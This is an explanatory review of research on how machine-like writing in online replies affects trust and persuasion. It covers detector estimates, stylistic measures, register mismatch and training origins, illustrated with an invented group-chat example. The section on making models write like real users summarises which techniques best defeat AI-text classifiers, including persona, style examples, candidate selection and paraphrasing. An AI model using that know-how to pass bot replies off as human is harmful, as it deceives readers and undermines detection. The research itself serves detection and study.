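# How sounding like an AI affects the persuasiveness and trustworthiness of replies in online discussion

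## Chatbot replies, their readers and what "AI-likeness" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can write a fluent answer to almost any question, and people now encounter those answers in forums, comment threads and group chats, where they expect to hear from other people. Many readers believe they can recognise this kind of writing. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) describes Reddit communities whose members judge whether a text, picture or video came from a machine. AI-likeness is how strongly a text strikes a reader as machine-written, whoever wrote it. Researchers in linguistics, communication and computer science study what creates that impression, and whether readers find a reply that "sounds like ChatGPT" less trustworthy or less persuasive.

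Take an invented example. In the group chat of an apartment building, Dana asks: "laptop dies after like 40 min unplugged. worth fixing or do i just get a new one". Luis answers a minute later: "fix it, did mine for 40 bucks and it's been fine since". Then a longer message appears under the name of Robin, another neighbour, who has given Dana's question to a chatbot and pasted in what came back:

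> Great question! Deciding whether to repair or replace a laptop can be challenging, and the right choice depends on several factors. If the device otherwise meets your needs, replacing the battery is generally a cost-effective and environmentally responsible solution. However, it is important to consider the age of the device, the availability of compatible parts and your long-term performance requirements. I would recommend consulting a qualified technician before making a final decision. I hope this helps, and please feel free to reach out if you have any further questions!

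Luis and Robin both lean towards a new battery. Luis gives a price in 12 words, while Robin's message is 89 words long, contains no errors and gives no price. Robin's message is also formal and impersonal. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) found these two traits among the most commonly reported across 44 studies.

Robin's formal paragraph would seem ordinary on a manufacturer's support page, but it doesn't suit a group chat. People expect a different register, or way of writing, in each setting, and in a group chat they expect fragments, lower case and personal experience. Robin's message is well formed but has a register mismatch, which linguists class as a kind of pragmatic infelicity. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats AI-likeness as a judgement about what is appropriate in a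 context, not a fixed property of the words. The paper also describes how the idea of an "AI voice" takes hold. People name features of chatbot writing and repeat the names to each other until a certain set of features counts as the way a machine writes. Linguists call this process enregisterment. The resulting picture may be inaccurate, so even a well-known tell, meaning a feature that readers take as a sign of AI writing, can be unreliable.

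### How AI text gets into a discussion

Robin pasted a chatbot's answer under a personal name. Plenty of people do something similar, and some platforms have encouraged it. LinkedIn, for example, built an AI writing button into its site. The practice ranges from Robin, who only pasted, to people who have an argument of their own and ask a chatbot to tidy the grammar. Fortune (2026) reported that a LinkedIn representative defended this sort of use to the site's members on the grounds that many people refine their thoughts with AI.

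A bot can also pose as a person, using software to write and post replies from an account with a human name and perhaps a photograph. LinkedIn claims to block hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, according to the same Fortune report. That figure does not include the comments that get through.

A bot can also post openly, under an account name or label that identifies it as software. It usually answers because somebody has called it, as X users do when they tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot. If Dana's building had a HelperBot in the chat and Dana had asked it the question, the same 89-word reply would have surprised nobody.

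Estimates of how common AI text is do not separate these routes, because a detector scores the words, which can be identical in all three. The most useful estimate for replies comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Its browser extension scans posts as users scroll past them, and some users agree to share the results. The results shared from late April 2026 into the summer covered 1,002,627 distinct posts, each longer than 50 words, from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports an average AI rate of 13.8%. On Reddit, the detector classed 11.6% of top-level posts as AI, but it classed 98.1% of replies as human-written. On LinkedIn, a top-level post was only 1.35 times as likely as a comment to be AI-generated, and among texts of similar length, comments had a slightly higher AI rate.

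Longer posts were more likely to be fully AI-generated, according to a breakdown reproduced in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. On X, fully AI-generated text made up 9% of posts between 50 and 250 words and 29% of longer ones. The shares were 3% and 13% on Reddit, and 30% and 41% on LinkedIn. Luis's 12 words would have been too short to be included, so the figures don't cover the short replies that fill most group chats.

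The 13.8% also depends on where the extension's users browse, since LinkedIn and Reddit together supplied about 70% of the items. Spero considers the figure a lower bound. He told 404 Media, for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that people who install a detector probably dislike AI text and mute the accounts that post it. That is plausible, but Spero is interpreting data from a detector he sells.

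Detectors also make errors. Spero puts Pangram's rate of false alarms at about one in 10,000. The rate was much higher when Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran EditLens, an open model that Pangram helped to develop, on LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words. EditLens classed 23.16% of posts from 2025–26 as "AI-generated", but it also mistakenly classed 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT's release that way. If it errs as often on the newer posts, the true share is (23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56), or about 18%, and somewhat more if it also misses some AI text. EditLens is not the product behind Pangram's figures, so its error rate does not apply directly to them, but it is a reason to treat any single percentage as approximate.

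More recently, GPTZero, a rival detection company, flagged as AI-generated 18% of the posts that its extension scanned between July and October 2026 on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, gives 42% for LinkedIn and about 5% for Reddit, both close to Pangram's figures. GPTZero's overall share rose from around 10% in February to just over 19% in October, but Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, notes that the early figure covers three platforms and the later one five. Part of the rise may come from this change, since one of the added platforms was Facebook, at 25%. Social media is not unusual in this respect. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages on the open web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August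 2026, after correcting for detector error.

Because so few Reddit replies are AI-written, even a skilled reader's suspicions can be mostly wrong. Among 1,000 replies, 19 of them AI, a reader who spots 90% of AI replies and wrongly suspects only 5% of human ones would correctly flag 17 replies and wrongly flag 49. Roughly three in four of those suspicions would be wrong, and most readers are surely less skilled than that. On LinkedIn, where AI text is many times more common, the same reader would usually be right.

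### Who wrote it, and who seems to have written it

In this field, "source" can mean three things. The actual source is who or what produced the message, whether a person, an AI, or a person using an AI. The disclosed source is what the reader is told about the actual source through a label, an account name or a statement. The perceived source is who or what the reader believes produced the message. Dana's chat shows how the three can differ. The 89-word text is the same in every row, and each row after the first changes only one column.

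| What happens | Actual source | Disclosed source | Perceived source, for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin pastes the chatbot's answer; Dana thinks "that's ChatGPT" | Person using an AI | Person | AI |
| Robin composes every word by hand; Dana thinks the same | Person | Person | AI |
| Robin pastes the answer and adds "this is from ChatGPT" | Person using an AI | AI | AI |
| Robin pastes the answer; Dana remembers Robin's stiff emails and suspects nothing | Person using an AI | Person | Person |

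AI-likeness is a further variable again. Dana may find the message extremely machine-like and still conclude, because of those emails, that Robin wrote it.

Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) weighed a comment's label against their own ideas about how people and machines write. Some suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because they seemed too polished, while others saw typos in comments labelled as AI and inferred a human author.

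These distinctions matter because a study that varies one kind of source is often used as evidence about another. Many label studies show every participant human-made material and change only what the label tells them. The disclosure penalty, which is the drop in trust or ratings when readers learn of AI use, is real, but it is an effect of the label. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out about this research, a label supplies a category, not evidence about the labelled material, and a design that holds the actual source constant cannot estimate that source's effect. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Comparing unlabelled chatbot replies with unlabelled human ones varies the actual source, and usually the style too, but it cannot show the effect of suspicion unless the researcher also asks readers who they think wrote each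 reply.

### Trust and persuasion

Readers can place trust in the message, the writer and the discussion as a whole. For Dana, trusting the message means accepting that a new battery is probably worth the money. Trusting the writer means believing that Robin is honest, competent and willing to make an effort for a neighbour. Trusting the discussion means expecting that a question put to the building will reach people who answer from their own experience. Morgenstern and colleagues cite long-standing research in which listeners draw conclusions about a speaker, rightly or wrongly, from the form of the speech, and then judge both the speaker and the statement accordingly. Dana can have one kind of trust without another. For example, Dana may believe everything Robin posted about batteries but think less of Robin for pasting it. If a third of the building started answering that way, Dana might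 still like each neighbour but stop asking the group questions.

Persuasion is a measured change in a reader's stance or behaviour. A researcher could ask Dana to rate how likely a repair is, from 0 to 10, before and after reading the replies, or could check a month later whether Dana bought a battery. Perceived persuasiveness is a reader's rating of how convincing a message is. Researchers often use it in place of measured persuasion because it is much easier to collect.

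Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between ratings of effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They took this as support for using ratings as a stand-in for actual persuasion when designing campaigns. The correlation shows that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it more, but it does not show whether the higher-rated of two messages persuades people more.

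In an invented example, three readers rate Robin's message 6, 5 and 4 for convincingness, and their stances move towards repair by 5, 4 and 3 points. Three others rate Luis's message 5, 4 and 3, and move by 6, 5 and 4 points. Across all six people, ratings and movement correlate at about .45, slightly higher than the published figure. Yet Luis's message has the larger average effect (5 points against 4) despite its lower average rating (4 against 5). Using the ratings to pick the more persuasive reply would therefore give the wrong answer. So a finding that readers rate AI-sounding replies as less convincing, or more convincing, doesn't establish how persuasive those replies are.

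### From features to persuasion

According to the popular account, a message like Robin's fails to persuade because of a chain of effects. Features of the text clash with the register of the group chat, which leads Dana to a conclusion about who wrote the message, a step known as source attribution. That conclusion lowers Dana's trust, which makes the advice less effective.

Each of these links can fail. Formal features don't clash with the setting on a support page. Where they do clash, Dana might decide that Robin is joking, copied the text from a website or learned English from textbooks. Dana might correctly identify a chatbot and not mind, having wanted a quick summary rather than a conversation. Or Dana might lose all patience with Robin but still order the battery because Luis had already made the case for it.

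Readers can also recognize a machine-written reply by something other than its wording. Dana might see a label before reading the reply, or notice that an 89-word answer appeared three seconds after the question. If a reply persuades poorly, suspicion of AI isn't necessarily the cause. Robin's message is long, hedges its one recommendation and sends Dana to a technician, while Luis names a price and reports that the repair has held up. Robin's message might persuade less than Luis's even if the reader never thought of chatbots.

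## How chatbot replies differ from what people write online

Simple counts can measure much of the difference between Luis's 12 words and Robin's 89. Researchers can run the same counts on thousands of replies, and the results don't depend on whether anyone suspects AI.

### Measuring a reply

A long text contains more of everything, so most measures are rates or ratios. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, uses these three, where N is the number of words in the text and V is the number of different words:

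- contraction rate = 1,000 × contractions / N
- first-person rate = 1,000 × first-person words / N
- type–token ratio = V / N

Tabach also measures the standard deviation of sentence length, which shows how much sentence lengths typically differ from the mean. For n sentences with lengths L₁ to Lₙ and mean length L̄, it is √[Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)² / n]. Robin's six sentences have 2, 19, 18, 21, 12 and 17 words, with a mean of 14.8. The squared differences from the mean add up to 242.8. Dividing by six gives 40.5, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 6.4 words.

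| Measure | Luis | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 89 |
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 83 | 0 |
| First-person words per 1,000 words | 83 | 22 |
| Nouns per 1,000 words | 83 | 191 |
| Letters or digits per word | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Type–token ratio | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | none (one sentence) | 6.4 |

Three of Luis's rates are the same because each counts a single word ("it's", "mine" and "bucks"). If Luis had typed "its", as people in group chats often do, the contraction rate would fall from 83 to zero. Robin's figures are also sensitive to small changes. Without "Great question!", the standard deviation drops from 6.4 to 3.0. The type–token ratio is misleading because Robin's score is lower only from writing more. Robin's first 12 words are also all different, so the two neighbours tie at 1.00 over the same length. These measures become informative when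 researchers average them over many replies of similar length.

Counting first-person words can also miss how they are used. Luis's "mine" refers to a laptop that Luis had repaired. Robin's two first-person words are in "I would recommend" and "I hope this helps", neither of which reports an experience.

The noun rate reflects phrases like "the availability of compatible parts", where a person might write "if you can still get parts". Turning verbs and adjectives into nouns, which linguists call nominalisation, makes a sentence sound official. In this example, it also leaves out the person who has to find the parts.

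Politeness and emotional tone are harder to measure than formatting, because headings, bullet points and bold type are visible in the text. For politeness and tone, researchers either count words from a ready-made list, such as words for affection or anger, or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from examples people have rated.

Stock phrases are easy to count, but it is harder to judge whether one is a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the moment requires. A single "Great question!" could be sincere, but it is a tic if the model says it in response to every question, including dull ones. To identify tics, researchers therefore need many answers from the same model and a sample of human writing with the same purpose.

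### Patterns across models

The survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc reports that AI text has more nouns and nominalisation, fewer first-person pronouns and more neutral sentiment than human writing. Two of the studies it covers found that sentence length varies less in AI text. Most of the studies that measured vocabulary found it less varied in AI text, but two found it more varied. Results for word length and average sentence length conflict.

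Of the 44 studies behind those findings, 25 used GPT-3.5, the old model that powered the original ChatGPT. The most common material was scientific writing, news and essays. A newer model doesn't necessarily share an older one's traits. In one of the surveyed studies, GPT-3.5 had a less varied vocabulary than human writers, while GPT-4 had a more varied one.

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) compares generated replies on X with real ones in English and German. In both languages, models given only a prompt wrote more complex sentences than people did and expressed positive emotion more often.

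*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tracks 24 features across 13 models, including Gemini Flash, OLMo-Instruct and the small, older pythia-410m. On average, 19.9 of the features differed from the baseline by more than 10%. Every model overused "However" at the start of a sentence, by 332% on average.

The em dash, probably the most famous tell, is much less consistent. In the same 13 models, it appeared at only 18.4% of its baseline rate. Freeburg (2026, *The Last Fingerprint*) counted em dashes in essays that twelve models wrote in February and March 2026. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A comment with many em dashes could therefore come from GPT-4.1 or from a person who likes them, and a comment with none could come from Llama.

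The most recent measurements come from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which examined nine models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5. The models chatted with a simulated user for up to 12 turns, fixed software bugs and wrote school essays. The researchers then counted features that make sentences hard to process. All nine models used rare word pairs more often than people did. They also used more verbs that normally need a living subject, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail". In chat, most also strung more nouns together, as in "a horror movie soundtrack generator".

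These sentences are compressed and odd, unlike Robin's message, which is padded and predictable. Both are noun-heavy, but a list of tells based on GPT-3.5 would miss much of the compressed writing. The human comparison for chat was film and television subtitles, which only roughly represent how neighbours type, so Clark and colleagues also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. It made rare word pairs less common for almost all the recent models, so more ordinary ways of making the same point had been available.

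The style also changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, but the difference exceeded the margin of error in only eight. The study includes no GPT-6 model, although OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Wu, Li and colleagues searched for evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

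### Making a model write like the people around it

All these figures describe models writing in more or less their default style, which somebody running a bot that poses as a person would try to change. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2025) tested how far that style can be changed. It used a classifier to try to tell machine from person, in place of the human judge in Alan Turing's original test.

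The researchers used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight were small versions of Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and the ninth was the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Each model replied to real posts in one sentence, writing as particular users: 250 people on X, 492 in Reddit's r/politics, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each. The classifier had to separate AI replies from an equal number of human ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

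When the models received only a description of the user, accuracy never fell below 85%. Replies on X were the hardest to identify. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the smaller 8B version.

Pagan and colleagues then added further adjustments one at a time, each on top of the ones before it.

| Adjustment | What it involves | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A description of the user's interests and style | Almost none, sometimes a slight rise |
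| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down by about 2–6% |
| Context | Related earlier posts by the same user | Down by a further 2–10% |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on human replies | Mixed: useful for chat-trained models, often harmful for others |
| Selection | Keeping the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies | Usually down by a further 5–10 points |

After all these steps, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. The pattern in the table makes sense, because a person given the same instructions would also find it much less useful to be told that Luis is practical and informal than to see ten things Luis has written. But each step was added to the earlier ones, so the study doesn't show what context would do without the style examples.

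To find out what gave the replies away, the researchers trained a second classifier on countable features. Before the adjustments, the most useful features included hashtags and emoji on X, and word count and word length on Bluesky. A toxicity score, a measure of rude or abusive language, helped on all three platforms. After the adjustments, hashtags and emoji mattered less, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity became more important on X and Reddit. In a separate count of 194 word categories, most differences in topic shrank or vanished, but positive emotion still set some models apart on X and Bluesky, as negative emotion did on Reddit.

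Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional tone is the most persistent difference. That is fair, although word length was the stronger single clue by the end. The importance of toxicity as a feature shows that it separates the groups, but not which group is ruder. Other studies suggest that chatbots are friendlier. Terčon and Dobrovoljc, for example, report in their survey that AI text usually lacks rude and aggressive expressions.

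Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, found that commercial models also express emotion very differently from people, so the gap isn't limited to small open models. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote tweets expressing ten emotions between December 2024 and March 2025. A classifier trained to recognise emotions in human tweets scored 0.77 on other human tweets and 0.18 on AI tweets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When trained on AI tweets instead, it scored 0.77 on AI tweets and 0.21 on human ones. The models evidently expressed emotion in consistent ways that differed from how people do it. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which forbade the models to name the emotion or use a synonym, a restriction the human tweeters didn't have.

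Alsadhan also shows how much a classifier can depend on surface wording. A BERT classifier, the same general type as the main one in the computational Turing test, caught 95% of the original AI tweets but 34% after a paraphrasing program rewrote them. The rewriting removed the clues that the classifier had learned, but it may not have made the tweets sound more human to a reader.

Adjusting AI replies to sound more human made their content less similar to what real users had written. Pagan and colleagues converted each AI reply and the real user's reply into lists of numbers that represent their content, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the persona alone, median similarity was 0.34 on Bluesky, 0.25 on Reddit and 0.18 on X. With the adjustments that best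 fooled the classifier, before any selection among candidate replies, it fell to 0.20 on Reddit and 0.16 on X. For Bluesky, the paper gives both 0.26 and 0.28.

Choosing among candidate replies showed more clearly that matching the meaning of the real reply conflicts with looking human. Picking the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply raised similarity to 0.51 on Bluesky, 0.36 on Reddit and 0.32 on X, but didn't reliably make the replies harder to detect. Picking the most human-looking candidate gave similarity scores of 0.32, 0.19 and 0.17, respectively. The two methods picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

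I would be cautious about interpreting the size of the loss, because the scores were already low and the study has no comparable figure for two people answering the same post.

Two neighbours who answer Dana with different advice would also score low, and both would sound human.

Fine-tuning looks more useful in an earlier study of counterspeech, a direct reply meant to make the writer of a hateful post reconsider. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compares 54,136 Llama 2 replies to hateful Reddit posts with 14,973 replies by Reddit users and 14,208 by paid crowd workers. Some AI replies came from a plain prompt, some were the best of several candidates, and some came from a model trained to aim for a particular outcome. A classifier separated all three kinds from human replies almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 or more out of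 1, but it scored 0.86 on replies from a model fine-tuned on human counterspeech.

Two research assistants attempted the same task on samples of 100 replies of each kind. They scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on the first three kinds but only 0.55 on the fine-tuned replies, which is close to guessing. Yet they agreed with each other on 94% of their judgements in the fine-tuned comparison, apparently because they shared an idea of how a machine writes that the fine-tuned model's replies no longer matched.

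The AI replies were slightly more polite on average, scoring 2.37 against 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 7, but 20% of them scored a 6, compared with 12% of the human replies. Many of the AI replies opened with phrases like "It's understandable that" and ended by recommending constructive conversation, whatever the post was about. Most of the AI methods also produced more first-person pronouns than people did, contrary to the usual finding. "I would encourage you to" and Robin's "I would recommend" both contain one.

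Reddit users were ruder but often more specific, and many of their replies scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well they addressed the particular post. The crowd workers' median score was 2.5. They repeated stock phrases such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", and the assistants sometimes mistook their replies for AI. People who write on demand to strangers, about something they have no stake in, can evidently write like a chatbot without using one. Field experiments are needed to test whether any of these differences changes how hateful posters behave.

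### When a person writes with the chatbot

Robin could have edited the chatbot's answer before posting it. *Can Humans Detect AI?*, from April 2026, suggests that many people in that position don't change much. Tabach asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with Claude Sonnet available to help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and the other nine did not.

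Tabach measured copying by comparing each piece with the chatbot's messages on shared three-word phrases, the longest identical passage, and the total amount of matching text. The overlap score was the highest of the three measures, with 1 meaning text pasted unchanged. The median was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Most people in both groups had pasted at least one answer almost unchanged. Contractions, first-person words, vocabulary and sentence variation were also similar in the two groups.

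Next, 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". Over 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Tabach takes this as a sign that judges noticed something the measures had missed.

A simpler explanation is that one of the warned writers never used the chatbot. Judges chose that person's two pieces 76% and 72% of the time. Without them, the warned group's share falls to 52.11% of 1,821 comparisons. Even if every judgement were independent, a result at least that far from 50% would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the judgements weren't independent because the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly. The experiment is too small to show that a warning makes AI-assisted writing sound more human, but it shows how little of the chatbot's wording some people remove.

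Writing with a chatbot's help can also pull a person's style towards the chatbot's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with AI had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. When three models revised human drafts, they cut pronouns by 40–60%, while people revising drafts usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. If Luis asked a chatbot to tidy up "did mine for 40 bucks", it might cut the pronoun "mine".

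### Where the style comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, tends to continue a text in the same style. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes instruction training and preference training. In instruction training, the model learns from example requests and answers. In preference training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

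*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of post-training as a whole. It compares how base models and their post-trained versions, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

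Commercial detectors are probably trained mostly on text from finished chatbots, which could exaggerate the gap. But Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each text matched passages in a large collection from before 2023, and the base models were again closer to human writing in all five genres. None of the genres was online chat. The computational Turing test partly makes up for this, since models without instruction training wrote the least detectable replies on social media.

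It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Researchers usually suspect preference ratings, and Clark and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this kind of training rewards longer answers, which would help explain Robin's 89 words. The evidence for particular phrases is weaker. Wu, Li and colleagues describe research on words such as "delve" that makes preference training a plausible cause but does not establish the mechanism. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to the "not X but Y" construction, and adds that the habit may have originally come from web copywriting. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, because it does not compare base models with post-trained ones.

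The compressed style of newer models may have a different origin. Clark and colleagues suspect it comes from training on checkable problems, where correct answers are rewarded even if they are hard to read, and where limited space favours brevity. They tested part of this idea by penalising long answers while a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, turned structured data into sentences. In runs without a safeguard that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, it learned to choose the shorter wording almost every time, for instance by leaving out an optional "that". The preference spread to similar constructions outside the training, but to only one of four unrelated ones. This suggests that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but it is conjecture that this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6.

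Freeburg traces chatbots' use of the em dash to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which asterisks make bold type and hash signs make headings. Much of the text that models learn from, especially on programming sites, uses Markdown. On this account, models learn to break text into labelled pieces, and in ordinary prose the dash is the only divider that still looks acceptable.

Part of this fits the measurements. When Freeburg told the twelve models to avoid Markdown, headings and bullet points almost disappeared, while GPT-4.1's use of em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. The link to training data is untested, because Freeburg didn't measure how often Markdown or dashes occur in it. The only comparison with a base model is also small. Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words before post-training and none afterwards,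 so in that case post-training removed the habit instead of strengthening it.

Freeburg discusses two rival explanations for the dash. Models may have picked it up from digitised nineteenth-century books, or raters may think it looks educated. A model trained on text with very little Markdown would help decide between them, but none suitable for a controlled comparison is available.

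## Why a reply can seem out of place, distant or ridiculous

Counting nouns and contractions measures how much Robin's message differs from Luis's, but it doesn't explain why the difference should bother Dana. Dana expects a certain way of writing in the group chat and looks for a reason when Robin's message departs from it.

### How a mismatch arises

According to research on register, the expectation comes from the situation. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) divides the situation into seven parts: the participants, their relationship, the channel, how people produce the text, the setting, the purpose and the topic. In Dana's building, neighbours who know each other slightly type with their thumbs, and the person asking wants to know whether to spend money. Thumb typing keeps messages short. Neighbours don't need to introduce themselves or sign off, and a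 question about one broken laptop prompts stories about other broken laptops.

Chaves and colleagues distinguish style, which they treat as a matter of taste, like preferring Shakespearean English to modern English, from register, whose features serve a purpose. "Please feel free to reach out if you have any further questions" is useful on a support page, where a customer may not know whether anyone will read a second message. It serves no purpose in the group chat, because Dana can type another question.

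The idea of infelicity comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who described how a grammatical sentence can fail to do what the speaker intends. If a bus passenger tells two strangers "I now pronounce you married," the sentence is correct English, but it doesn't marry them. Morgenstern and colleagues extend the term to mismatches like Robin's. They also draw on the linguist Dell Hymes, who argued that speakers need to know how to use a language appropriately as well as how to form its sentences.

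How Dana will react to an infelicitous message is a separate question, which expectancy violations theory addresses. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed the theory in the 1970s to explain reactions to people who stand too close or too far away. It holds that people notice a departure from what they expected, interpret it and judge the other person accordingly. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) applies the theory to chatbots and stresses the unpleasant case, in which erratic behaviour makes a conversation partner seem less credible. But Burgoon also allowed for welcome surprises. If Robin normally ignores the group, Dana might be touched to get an 89-word message.

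Expectations also depend on who is writing. Dana has read Robin's stiff emails, so a stiff message from Robin would surprise her less than the same message from Luis. If Robin suddenly wrote "lol just get a new battery", Dana might wonder whether Robin had really written it.

According to *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), communication accommodation theory, associated with the psychologist Howard Giles, holds that speakers adapt their language to manage affiliation, reduce social distance or express an identity. Luis answers a lower-case question in lower case. Robin doesn't adjust, and Dana may take this as coldness even if Robin only meant to be thorough.

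Matching another person's style can also go wrong. *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025) notes that people judge such accommodation harshly when it seems insincere or inappropriate. An adult who uses a teenager's slang with the teenager may get this reaction.

Researchers often measure matching on function words, such as articles and pronouns, because people choose these words without much thought. If two people use a type of word at rates a and b, their score for it is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where 1 means identical rates. The overall score is the average across several types of word. Dana's question has one article in 17 words and Robin's answer has 10 in 89, so Robin scores 0.69 for articles. Luis uses no articles and scores 0, which makes Robin the better match on this measure. Scores like these mean little for such short messages, and they leave out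 what Dana would notice first, such as the length and the capital letters.

Ten years ago, a paragraph like Robin's might have made readers think Robin worked in customer service. Replies could seem out of place before chatbots existed, but now readers may also suspect that a chatbot wrote them.

### What students and Wikipedia editors notice

Morgenstern and colleagues studied two very different groups to find out what people cite when they decide that a text came from an AI. One group was high school students and undergraduates in Vermont, who filled in 74 surveys at educational workshops between June and October 2026. Three open questions produced 220 usable answers. One asked what makes something seem AI-generated, and another asked what AI writing is like. For the third, students read a short argument about whether it is ever acceptable to ghost someone and had to explain why one person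 had said that the other's reply felt like ChatGPT.

The second group was the editors of English Wikipedia, who can tag a page with a warning if they think it contains AI text. The researchers collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026, and editors had given a reason for 6,046 of them. The students were answering a researcher's questions, whereas the editors were justifying a decision to their colleagues. The researchers didn't check who or what had written the texts in either case, so the evidence only concerns who or what people thought had written them.

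They sorted the reasons into five kinds, one of which appeared only on Wikipedia.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from students | Examples from Wikipedia editors |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | "fancy words and metaphors", "overly formal" | "excessive dashes", leftover formatting symbols |
| Content | Refusing to commit to an opinion | "puffery", invented citations |
| The author | Somebody who puts no effort into the conversation | A user with a record of posting AI text |
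| Vibes | "soulless", "sounds fake" | "AI-esque" |
| External resources | None | A shared list of signs, a noticeboard, a detection tool |

Much of this evidence lies outside the text. About 22% of the reasons editors gave concerned a particular user's pattern of AI use. Similarly, Dana might suspect Robin's message because Robin pasted an AI-written one last week.

The students and editors contradicted each other most clearly on neutrality. Students described AI writing as "super neutral", unemotional and unwilling to take a side, while editors complained of a promotional tone, "fake profundity" and text that was "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to what each setting demands. A friend asked about ghosting should care about the answer, but an encyclopedia article shouldn't sound as if its author has a stake in the subject. Robin's "the right choice depends on several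 factors" is the kind of sentence the students disliked, though few people on Wikipedia would object to it.

The students also disagreed about the signs of AI writing. Some thought it was flowery and others thought it was plain. Some looked for mistakes and others for the lack of them, and one student described it as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Even so, more than 90% of respondents felt they could at least sometimes recognize it.

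In these answers, students wrote "overly formal", "too detailed" and "overly friendly", although "formal", "detailed" and "friendly" would have been enough to describe a fixed set of features. "Too" and "overly" imply a limit, and the limit for formality depends on the occasion. A wedding invitation can be much more formal than a message about a laptop. This also helps to explain how people can find AI writing both too friendly and too formal. In a group chat, "Great question!" is too friendly and "environmentally responsible solution" is too formal, and Robin's message contains both. One student explicitly compared the writing with its setting, saying that the dashes seemed "kinda out of place for a conversation that seems more informal".

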